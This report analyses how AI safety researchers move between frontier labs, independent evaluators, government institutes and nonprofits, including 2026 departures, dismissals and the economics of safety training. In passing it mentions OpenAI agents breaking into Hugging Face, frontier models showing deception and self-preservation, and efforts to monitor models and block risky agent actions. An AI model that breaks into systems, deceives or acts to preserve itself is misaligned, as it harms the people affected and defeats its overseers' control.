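Lilian Weng is the clearest example in the table of a safety leader who moved to a company that mainly builds models. When she left OpenAI in November 2024, after almost seven years there, she was vice president of research and safety and ran the safety systems team. She said she wanted to reset and explore something new. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and others.

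Her career doesn't fit the critics' account very well. She had worked on robotics and on applying OpenAI's models to products before the company asked her to build a safety systems team after GPT-4 launched. Safety was one part of her broader career in AI research, and starting a company was partly a return to the other parts. She also left to become a founder, not because a capabilities team outbid a safety team for her. Founders have more control than people in almost any other job, and their shares could be worth far more than a salary.

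Still, one of the most experienced managers in OpenAI's safety work left for a competitor. Someone trained only in safety might have found that move harder. That is a reason to expect different behaviour from safety staff who came from general machine learning, and labs have begun to recruit more of them.

### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

In late summer 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, both to join METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) linked both moves to the researchers' concerns about increasingly capable systems.

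In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition makes every frontier company, not only Anthropic, invest too little in safety, because they have too much to lose by falling behind. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

He wanted to slow capabilities progress, or at least stop it from speeding up. He thought the technical tools for this could be built, but that political will was missing, along with legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together. He doubted that the public would support limits while only the companies could see how fast their models were improving. An independent organisation that inspects the labs could change that, so he saw moving to METR as a way to do something he couldn't do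 from inside a lab.

Benton did not mention pay. METR's salaries are close to those at labs, but it has no shares to offer, so he probably gave up a good deal of money.

He also described colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building but stayed because they felt less careful people would replace them if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, his former manager, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% and was still at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that senior staff there had publicly endorsed Coxon's warning that week. Fear of AI is therefore a poor predictor of who leaves, since people who agree about the danger can disagree about where they can do most to reduce it.

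### The people Kokotajlo counted

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had lost about 14 of its 30 AGI safety staff by August 2024. The field lost fewer, because some of those who left continued to work on safety elsewhere.

Goldman named ten of the people who had left, including Leike and Sutskever. Five of them (Leike, Schulman, Kirchner, Burns and Uesato) went into safety work at Anthropic. If all ten were among Kokotajlo's 14 leavers, safety work as a whole lost at most nine people. The loss may have been far smaller, since it is mostly unclear where the others went.

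Kokotajlo gave the figures from memory after he had left OpenAI, and they depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. He didn't include people who worked on the safety of the company's existing models. An OpenAI spokesperson did not offer a different count, but said the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems. The estimate stops in August 2024, so it doesn't cover the people OpenAI has hired since then, such as Korbak and Balesni, or the 16 who remained.

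Besides the company's focus on products, he suspected people were leaving because many of his colleagues, like him, thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to handle it. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what they could say. His own doubts began before November 2023, and the removal of three safety-minded board members that month confirmed them.

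### The reasons leavers gave

Researchers who left gave a few kinds of public explanation, and several gave more than one. Leike and Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Brundage wanted to publish more freely, and he and Benton thought they would have more influence from outside. Steven Adler, who announced his departure in January 2025, said the pace of AI development terrified him. Weng wanted a change.

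Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 for more personal reasons. Around the same time, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported resignations at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sharma, who hoped to study poetry, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

Some of these people had joined a lab because they were worried about AI. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), which supported a California safety bill, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe. They resigned when they no longer trusted the company to develop those systems responsibly.

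New York Magazine found a similar change of mind when it interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to a Chinese summary by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, they had known about the risks when they joined but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some feared losing control of the technology. Others objected to military work, or thought they could study unemployment and social change better elsewhere. Employees complained that managers listened carefully, promised changes and then did nothing. At least one of the eight, Coxon, had not held a safety post.

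None of these explanations includes pay, but people rarely announce that they are leaving for more money. A better test is whether they probably earned more afterwards. Seven people in the table left a lab for a nonprofit, a government institute or independent work, none of which can offer shares in a frontier lab. For them, pay was almost certainly a reason to stay. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares.

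The nine who went to safety teams at labs are harder to judge. Korbak and Balesni came from a government institute and a small evaluator, so they probably got large raises. The others moved from one lab to another, and the terms of their pay packages are private.

Resignation letters also reveal little about the main problem critics describe, because a safety researcher who accepts a better-paid post on a capabilities team at the same company has no reason to publish one. The letters can show that disagreement with employers is a common reason for leaving a lab, but not how many people capabilities teams attracted.

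### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. Their case is separate from competitive hiring because no rival drew them away. OpenAI and the three disagree about why they were dismissed.

OpenAI accused the safety team members it fired of breaking its rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations of clear policies. It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

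The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate account online:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its audit of the break-in. He said OpenAI gave him its objection to how he had dealt with METR only in a meeting, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.
- Wang, a programme manager, said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
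- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also denied telling the news site The Information about their concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Their larger fear was that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

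Both sides could be partly right. A company has to protect its secrets, and someone who shares too much with an auditor may break a rule despite good intentions. But an auditor can't do its job unless employees are willing to talk to it. Without seeing the policies and the messages, outsiders can't tell whether these researchers went beyond what their jobs required.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for leaking. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment. *OpenAI #8*, from the newsletter thezvi, relayed his claim that such discussions were normal at the company, which several dozen former colleagues reportedly confirmed. He later started an investment firm, so safety research lost him even though no capabilities team had made him an offer.

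If Korbak, Balesni and Wang take other safety jobs, their dismissals will not have reduced the number of safety researchers. The effect on people still at OpenAI could be larger. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. A researcher who believes that may become less willing to help METR, or may leave.

### Recruitment at METR and other evaluators

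Independent evaluators have struggled to find staff as demand for their work has grown. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, reported in August that METR had about 35 people and couldn't fill its posts despite advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said it could raise the money to become several times larger but was limited by the number of suitable people.

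Barnes's account fits with labs outbidding METR, since they can add shares to a similar salary. It fits equally well with a shortage of candidates that would exist at any salary, or with a hiring standard that few applicants meet. METR could help to separate these explanations by publishing how many people refuse its job offers and where they go instead. If most of those people joined capabilities teams, competitive hiring would be a large part of the problem. If METR makes few offers because few applicants pass its tests, higher pay elsewhere matters less, except where it keeps good people from applying.

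New laws could make the shortage worse. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, examined proposals for frontier developers to be audited by private bodies independent of the government and the AI industry. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that has auditors check whether companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would go further, requiring a yearly audit and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months.

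The Massachusetts bill would mean about four reviews a year for a company with one frontier model, or 20 for five such companies. In October, METR arranged for six of its staff to get access similar to that of employees. If each of five labs needed six auditors, that would take 30 people, almost all of METR.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an auditor would face. Nat Purser of AVERI, which designs standards for audits, said regular auditing is very intensive but thought the problem could be overcome. Training enough auditors may take longer than legislators expect. Representative Sara Jacobs said a federal bill she was preparing would have the government do some of the work in the meantime.

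### Universities and government institutes

Universities would have to train many of these auditors, so they matter even if they employ few full-time safety researchers. The Census study by Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers have moved from universities to companies, but it doesn't separate safety from other subjects. A professor who joins a lab's safety team adds to its safety research but may leave PhD students without a supervisor. The loss appears only years later, when fewer people finish their training.

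The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has gained staff from labs and lost staff to them. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead the institute's research. Korbak was still at the institute in July 2025, when he and Balesni led a widely signed paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. Both men later continued this work at OpenAI.

One arrival and one departure can't show whether the institute is losing people faster than it replaces them. Its annual turnover rate is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number of staff. If 30 people left an institute of 200, the rate would be 15%. That might be harmless if most were on short contracts, but serious if they were the most experienced testers. The institute is part of a government department, so anyone can request these figures under Britain's freedom of information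 law, though the answer may not include where people went.

Four people in the table (Benton, Engels, Irving and Brundage) moved from a lab to an evaluator, a government institute or a body that sets audit standards, and two (Korbak and Balesni) moved the other way. These moves don't support the idea of a one-way drain into labs. However, the table may overrepresent departures from labs, because someone leaving a lab to oversee it is more newsworthy than a civil servant taking a job in industry.

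### How job offers can weaken outside scrutiny

When someone moves from an evaluator to a lab's safety team, one fewer safety researcher can criticise that lab from outside. That person may do more good inside, where they see new models earlier and can fix the problems they find. Korbak used his position at OpenAI to help METR with its audit. But OpenAI could quickly end that role, which it couldn't have done if he had still worked for the British government.

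Job offers can also affect evaluators who never move. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the employment check in the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and open job offers. In his invented example, a man evaluates his sister's AI company while she offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares. He worries about losing both the job and future invitations to evaluate the company if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one.

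The example is a caricature, but it illustrates a harm from competitive hiring that no count of departures would include. If half of an evaluator's staff hoped to work at a lab one day, their reports might become gentler without anyone resigning. This could happen without labs intending it, as long as they kept hiring from the organisations that assess them. The example doesn't show that any real evaluator has softened a report.

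US accounting rules partly address the same problem. A firm may not audit a listed company whose chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would make a lab less eager to recruit from the organisation that evaluates it, because it would then have to find a new evaluator. But there are so few evaluators that the lab might not find a suitable replacement, and the public would lose the evaluation.

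A waiting period could also apply to people who join evaluators from the labs. Bak-Coleman objects to recent employment as well as to future jobs, and former lab staff may have friends at the company they assess or own shares in it. But they also know where to look for problems, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would exclude many of the few qualified people. A narrower rule would bar them only from assessing their former employer. If that bar lasted one year, Benton could not assess Anthropic until late August 2027, but could assess OpenAI or Google DeepMind immediately.

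## Do researchers leave capabilities work for safety work?

Some researchers leave capabilities work for safety work. They include Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, and John Schulman, who helped lead the development of ChatGPT. They are hard to count because many capabilities researchers have gone to Anthropic, which both researches safety and trains frontier models. Of the well-known people discussed here, six took jobs that were clearly in safety. The number rises to 14 if every job at Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence counts as safety work. Three of the six later joined or founded companies that build new models.

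### Moves to nonprofits

Bengio spent decades at the University of Montreal making neural networks better at learning from data. He co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced attention, a technique that today's language models rely on. In 2023 he began to warn publicly about the risks of advanced AI and turned his research towards them. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, which said in its announcement that it was founded in response to evidence that frontier models were developing dangerous behaviour, including deception and self-preservation (LawZero, 2025). Bengio planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, to concentrate on LawZero, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

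LawZero wants to build an AI system that answers questions and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. Before an AI agent took an action, such a system could estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio doesn't think a technical method is enough, because people could misuse even a safe one for political ends, so LawZero also appointed a prominent board, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

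This is clearly safety work, but Bengio's move is weak evidence about researchers at labs. He was a professor who could choose his own subject, and he didn't have to give up a lab's salary or shares to change it.

Jacob Hilton left OpenAI in 2023 for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to explain and predict what neural networks do. He had worked at OpenAI for several years, mainly on reinforcement learning. His research there included methods that help systems learn games faster, which is capabilities work. But he also co-wrote TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, so he had begun to work on safety before he changed employer.

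Igor Babuschkin's departure from xAI is harder to count as a move into safety work. He co-founded the company with Elon Musk in 2023, after building AI systems at DeepMind and OpenAI. In August 2025 he left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research and back AI start-ups. His money may pay for safety work, but he isn't doing that work himself, and some of the start-ups may make AI more capable.

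The cases from 2026 are less clear still. In August a group of former Google researchers was planning a system that combines people and AI to stop models from going rogue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). Their project is safety work, but only those who built models at Google moved to it from capabilities work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team in September because he thought capabilities work was too dangerous, but he quit the industry instead of taking a safety job.

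### The founding of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. They were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology quickly without enough safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

Several of Anthropic's founders had done both kinds of work. Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, and Tom Brown both co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF. They also helped build GPT-3, and Brown was the lead author of the paper introducing it. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked on scaling laws. Anthropic's founding can therefore be seen as capabilities researchers turning to safety, or as safety researchers starting to train frontier models. The second description fits Nick Joseph better, since he went from OpenAI's safety team to Anthropic's pretraining team.

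Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said a safe superintelligent system would be the company's first and only product, so the pressure to sell other products wouldn't distract them. Levy had been a researcher at OpenAI. Gross was an investor who had earlier worked on machine learning at Apple, so he wasn't leaving a capabilities job. The company has published very little research, so outsiders can't easily tell how its staff divide their time between safety and capabilities.

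Competitive hiring can also keep people in capabilities work. To stop some employees from joining Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI reportedly offered them bonuses of more than $2 million, plus shares worth $20 million or more. If any of them would have done safety research there, the offers kept them out of the field even though nobody changed jobs.

### Engineers moving to Anthropic

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic kept 80% of its new employees for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

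SignalFire did not explain whether it compared the number of people who moved or each person's chance of moving. The two measures could differ greatly because the companies were not the same size. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If 80 go from OpenAI to Anthropic and ten go the other way, the ratio of people is 8 to 1. But that is 4% of OpenAI's engineers and 2% of Anthropic's, so an OpenAI engineer is only twice as likely to move.

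The figures also cover engineers of all kinds. Someone who left ChatGPT's payment system to build Claude's would count as much as someone who left pretraining to study alignment. SignalFire uses its data to help the start-ups it invests in recruit staff, so it had no particular reason to separate safety from other work. Its employment dates came from LinkedIn profiles, which can be outdated. SignalFire also thought some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff for others to recruit.

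The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), has no new ratios for moves between labs. It describes frontier labs as increasingly like ordinary technology companies, with about 9% of their staff in human resources and recruiting.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that followed 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, so its sample is closer to the group of interest here. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki didn't separate safety from capabilities work either.

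If concern about safety were the main reason for leaving DeepMind, Meta would be a surprising second choice. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons:

- large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft
- the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public
- low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race

Zeki's researchers suggested that tighter rules on publishing may also have made DeepMind less attractive. Some researchers disliked the change from open-ended science to improving Google's Gemini models. Three of the scientists behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. One was John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The three had been applying AI to biology, and there is no public evidence that they moved to work on safety.

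Anthropic's growth explains much of the imbalance. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and in 2025 it hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left. At those rates, a company that starts the year with 100 researchers hires about 159 more and loses seven. Many of the 159 will come from rivals, because few other people have the right experience. Even if none of them cared about safety, far more people would join Anthropic than leave it.

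### Does joining Anthropic count as moving into safety?

Anthropic gives two main reasons why a company concerned about safety should build frontier models. The first is that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and researchers who don't have one can't study it. Joseph's example of very long prompts that got around safeguards is one such case. The second is that a leading company can adopt a safety practice and put pressure on others to do the same. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

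Both reasons depend on the belief that other companies will build these systems anyway. If they will, the world may be safer with a careful company among the leaders, and an engineer who makes Claude more competitive is helping safety indirectly.

Critics reply that OpenAI and Google have to release better models sooner if Anthropic might overtake them, which leaves all of the labs less time for safety research. Competition can also make a careful company less cautious. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The timing of the other labs' frameworks is weak evidence for Anthropic's influence, since governments were also asking for such policies in 2023 and 2024.

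Coxon's career fits the critics' account. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because he wanted a more cautious employer, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He did pretraining at both companies. He thought Anthropic's staff were sincere and understood the danger, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He resigned after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety. But he expected the race to force it to cut corners, and he thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify pressing ahead.

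Anthropic's leaders disputed little of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon on balance, though his own plan was for the company to keep building. The two sides agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether frontier AI would arrive almost as soon without Anthropic. If it would, the company adds a lot of safety research while adding little danger. If Anthropic has made its rivals faster, some of that research only makes up for danger the company helped create.

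When Coxon moved from pretraining at OpenAI to pretraining at Anthropic, the numbers of people in capabilities work and in safety work both stayed the same. The move could still help safety, but only if Anthropic uses its success better than OpenAI would have.

### Changes of work within a lab

A capabilities researcher can also move to safety without leaving the company. Jeffrey Wu co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He then joined the company's Alignment team and was a lead author of the InstructGPT paper. Sutskever and Lilian Weng took charge of safety teams at OpenAI in 2023, after years of other work there.

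Ordinary staff made similar moves. When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it said researchers from other teams would join the existing alignment staff. It also invited applications from machine learning experts who had not worked on alignment. In 2026, OpenAI still advertised its Agent Safety job to people without safety experience.

Labs can reassign many people when their priorities change. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that over the previous year DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its 2020s protein papers, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. There are no reports of a lab moving people from capabilities to safety on that scale.

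### Two ways to count the same people

The table lists the well-known moves, starting with the clearest. The strict count includes only people whose new job was mainly safety work. The broad count adds everyone who joined Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence from capabilities work, whatever their new role.

| Person | Earlier work | Later work | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | University research on neural networks | LawZero, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
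| Jacob Hilton | Reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Alignment Research Center, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Jeffrey Wu | GPT-2 at OpenAI | OpenAI's Alignment team, by 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Superalignment, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Lilian Weng | Robotics and products at OpenAI | OpenAI's safety systems team, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| John Schulman | ChatGPT at OpenAI | Safety at OpenAI, then Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
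| Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI | Founded Anthropic, 2021 | No | Yes |
| Daniel Levy | Research at OpenAI | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby | Research at Google | Anthropic, by 2025 | No | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI | Pretraining at Anthropic, 2026 | No | Yes |

The strict count is six and the broad count is 14. The strict count excludes Parmar and Houlsby because neither is known to have taken a safety job. Both counts exclude the AlphaFold scientists because their earlier work was mostly on biology.

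The gap would be even wider for less famous people. Suppose 100 engineers join Anthropic from rival labs and ten of them join safety teams. Under the broad count, 100 people have moved into safety, but only ten have under the strict count. A critic who thinks Anthropic mainly speeds up the race could even count the other 90 as a loss for safety. The strict count fits this report's definition of safety work because it depends on what each person does, not on how the employer describes itself.

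### How long they stay

John Schulman worked on safety for about nine months. He took charge of OpenAI's safety research in May 2024, then joined Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. In February 2025 he left Anthropic, and he soon became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, which Weng had helped found. Anyone who counted only his move to Anthropic would have recorded a lasting gain for safety.

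Weng and Sutskever didn't stay in safety posts for long either. She left OpenAI within two years of starting the safety systems team, and he led Superalignment for ten months before leaving to start Safe Superintelligence. Of the six people in the strict count, these three went on to companies that intend to build new models. Wu left OpenAI in 2024, and his next job is unclear. The moves by Bengio and Hilton, who went to nonprofits, have lasted longest. Two people are too few to show that nonprofits keep researchers in safety work longer, but someone at a nonprofit would have to change employer to return to capabilities work.

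Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left in mid-2025 to work on AI products at Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the whole company. His move shows that a rival's money can attract the head of a company with "safe" in its name, but it is a poor example of a safety researcher moving to capabilities work, because he had been an investor and manager and was not known for safety research.

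How long researchers stay affects how much safety work these moves produce. If ten people a year move from capabilities to safety and each stays for nine months, seven or eight of them are working in safety at any time, compared with 50 if each stays for five years.

### Comparing the two directions

Among well-known people who have moved since the start of 2024, the larger flow depends on how Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are classified:

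| | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Into safety work | 2 (Schulman, Bengio) | 6 (also Levy, Parmar, Houlsby, Coxon) |
| Out of safety work and into capabilities | 4 (Sutskever, Weng, Madry, Schulman) | 4 (Weng, Madry, Schulman, Gross) |

Aleksander Madry is included because OpenAI moved him from Preparedness to reasoning research, and Schulman is counted in both directions because he moved twice. Safety lost two more people than it gained on the strict count, but gained two more than it lost on the broad count. Neither difference means much with so few people, and one more name could change it.

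Publicity also distorts the comparison. Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views within a week, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's in 2024, according to paddo. Moves between teams at the same lab, in either direction, rarely get coverage.

Those quiet moves could favour safety even if safety researchers are much more likely to switch, because labs have far more people in capabilities work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, and in one year 2% of the first group and 10% of the second switch. The safety teams gain 20 people and lose five, a net gain of 15. But the five who left may have been experienced leaders, and the 20 who joined may need a year or more to learn the field.

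## Is safety training worthwhile if some of its graduates join capabilities teams?

A training programme that sends eight people into safety work for every one it sends into capabilities work, as MATS reportedly does, raises the share of AI researchers who work on safety. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one, the share would rise even if the programme sent eight people into capabilities work for every one it sent into safety. But this share may not be the right thing to measure. Some critics think faster progress does more harm than extra safety researchers can undo, and some think safety research at frontier labs is itself harmful.

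### The break-even ratio

Suppose S people work on safety and C people work on capabilities. A programme adds s people to the first group and c to the second. It raises the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers if

(S + s) / (C + c) > S / C

Multiplying both sides by C(C + c) gives CS + Cs > CS + Sc. Subtracting CS and dividing by SC leaves

s / S > c / C

The programme therefore has to increase the safety workforce by a larger percentage than the capabilities workforce. It breaks even when the percentages are equal, or s / c = S / C.

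If there were 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, one more person would add 0.1% to the first group and 0.01% to the second. The break-even ratio would then be one safety entrant to ten capabilities entrants. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates of the real workforce.

In the online discussion where the 8:1 figure appeared, a commenter used the same numbers for a deliberately pessimistic case in which MATS sends 500 people into each kind of work. Safety would grow by 50%, to 1,500 people, and capabilities by 5%, to 10,500, so the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven.

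MATS's view of the break-even ratio has become more lenient. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, estimated that one more typical MATS participant in safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, which implies a ratio between 1:5 and 1:10. He thought safety had more easy problems left to solve, and that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". The 2026 comment that reported the 8:1 figure, almost certainly also by Kidd, gives a break-even ratio closer to 1:100, though it also describes 1:10 as reasonable. It gives no reason for the change. On headcount alone, 1:100 would require 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

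MATS benefits from a lenient ratio, but choosing between 1:10 and 1:100 hardly affects the assessment of its own graduates. Their ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is 8:1, which is 80 times better than the first figure and 800 times better than the second. The programme would do net harm only if one extra capabilities researcher did more damage than eight extra safety researchers did good.

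Another commenter objected that many safety jobs should count as capabilities jobs, because they make present models behave well without producing methods that would work on far more capable ones. Suppose that is true of 60 of the 80 graduates in safety jobs, and ten other graduates have ordinary capabilities jobs. The programme has then added 20 people to safety and 70 to capabilities, a ratio of 1:3.5, which is still better than 1:10.

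### When safety researchers also speed up capabilities

The calculation so far assumes that people in safety jobs contribute nothing to capabilities, which is hard to believe after RLHF. Suppose instead that each safety researcher also does half as much for capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher, and that a programme produces eight safety researchers and one capabilities researcher:

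- The eight increase safety research by 8/1,000, or 0.8%.
- They also do the capabilities work of four people. With the ninth graduate, that makes five, an increase of 5/10,000, or 0.05%.

The first increase is 16 times the second. The programme does net harm only if a 1% increase in capabilities research does more than 16 times as much harm as a 1% increase in safety research does good. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions:

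| Capabilities work done by each safety researcher, compared with a full-time capabilities researcher | Increase in safety research | Increase in capabilities research | Weight on capabilities at which the programme breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| A quarter | 0.8% | 0.03% | 27 |
| Half | 0.8% | 0.05% | 16 |
| The same | 0.8% | 0.09% | 9 |

If safety researchers do half as much for capabilities as capabilities researchers do, four-fifths of the programme's contribution to capabilities comes from people who stayed in safety. Keeping the ninth graduate in safety would only raise the break-even weight from 16 to 20. Someone who worries that MATS speeds up AI should therefore probably care more about which safety research its graduates do than about the few who join capabilities teams.

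### Objections to counting researchers

Having a larger share of researchers work on safety may not help if dangerous AI also arrives sooner. One of the anonymous experts who advised 80,000 Hours imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it. In this scenario, someone destroys everything with AGI five years after its invention. Researchers can do half the work in those five years, so they need 10 years before AGI arrives to do the other half.

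If safety researchers need ten years to solve the problem and AGI is exactly ten years away, they finish just in time. If each side then gains 500 people, as in the commenter's example, and AI progress speeds up by 5% to match the growth in the capabilities workforce, AGI arrives about six months earlier, before the problem is solved, even though the safety field has grown by half. This assumes that safety work is a series of steps that extra people can't shorten. If 50% more researchers could finish even 10% sooner, they would more than make up for the lost months.

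Researchers also differ greatly in ability. Another expert thought that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress. In the eight-to-one example, if safety researchers do nothing for capabilities, the ninth graduate would have to do the work of 80 average capabilities researchers to cancel out the other eight. That is implausible for an ordinary fellow, but perhaps not for someone who starts a frontier lab.

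One participant in the discussion of the 8:1 figure argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought that anyone who counts the labs as a result of those efforts should probably conclude that the efforts have done more harm than good. Others replied that, by the same reasoning, the efforts deserve credit for the whole movement to reduce AI risk. Nobody knows how AI would have developed without them.

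We also don't know what the graduates would have done without the training. Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS participants would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical one was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, which would put off people who only wanted a job in AI. Someone who would have joined a capabilities team anyway adds nothing to c by doing so after MATS. If MATS leads that person into safety instead, s rises by one and capabilities teams have one fewer researcher. This argument may be weaker now, because some fellows have no degree and might not have found work in AI without the programme.

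The estimate also needs correcting in the opposite direction, because some graduates would have gone into safety without any training. Suppose this is true of six of the eight, while the one in capabilities is there only because of the programme. The programme then adds two safety researchers, a 0.2% increase. If those two also each do half a capabilities researcher's work, the increase in capabilities work is 0.02%, and the break-even weight falls from 16 to 10.

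Restricting safety training would probably not slow the labs much either. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalled an influential 2022 memo warning that rapid growth would dilute the safety field's quality. Frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. Such growth also loosens the break-even ratio. If the capabilities workforce doubled to 20,000 while safety stayed at 1,000, the ratio would move from 1:10 to 1:20.

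### Is safety research at frontier labs harmful?

If safety research inside labs does more harm than good, many of the people counted above as gains are really losses. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gives four main reasons to think so:

- Safety methods can't keep up with engineers who make models ever more complex and connect them to more of the outside world.
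- Methods for inspecting and aligning models help labs sell more general products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
- Competition changes what labs want, and managers can order safety researchers to do work they never agreed to.
- A safety team makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

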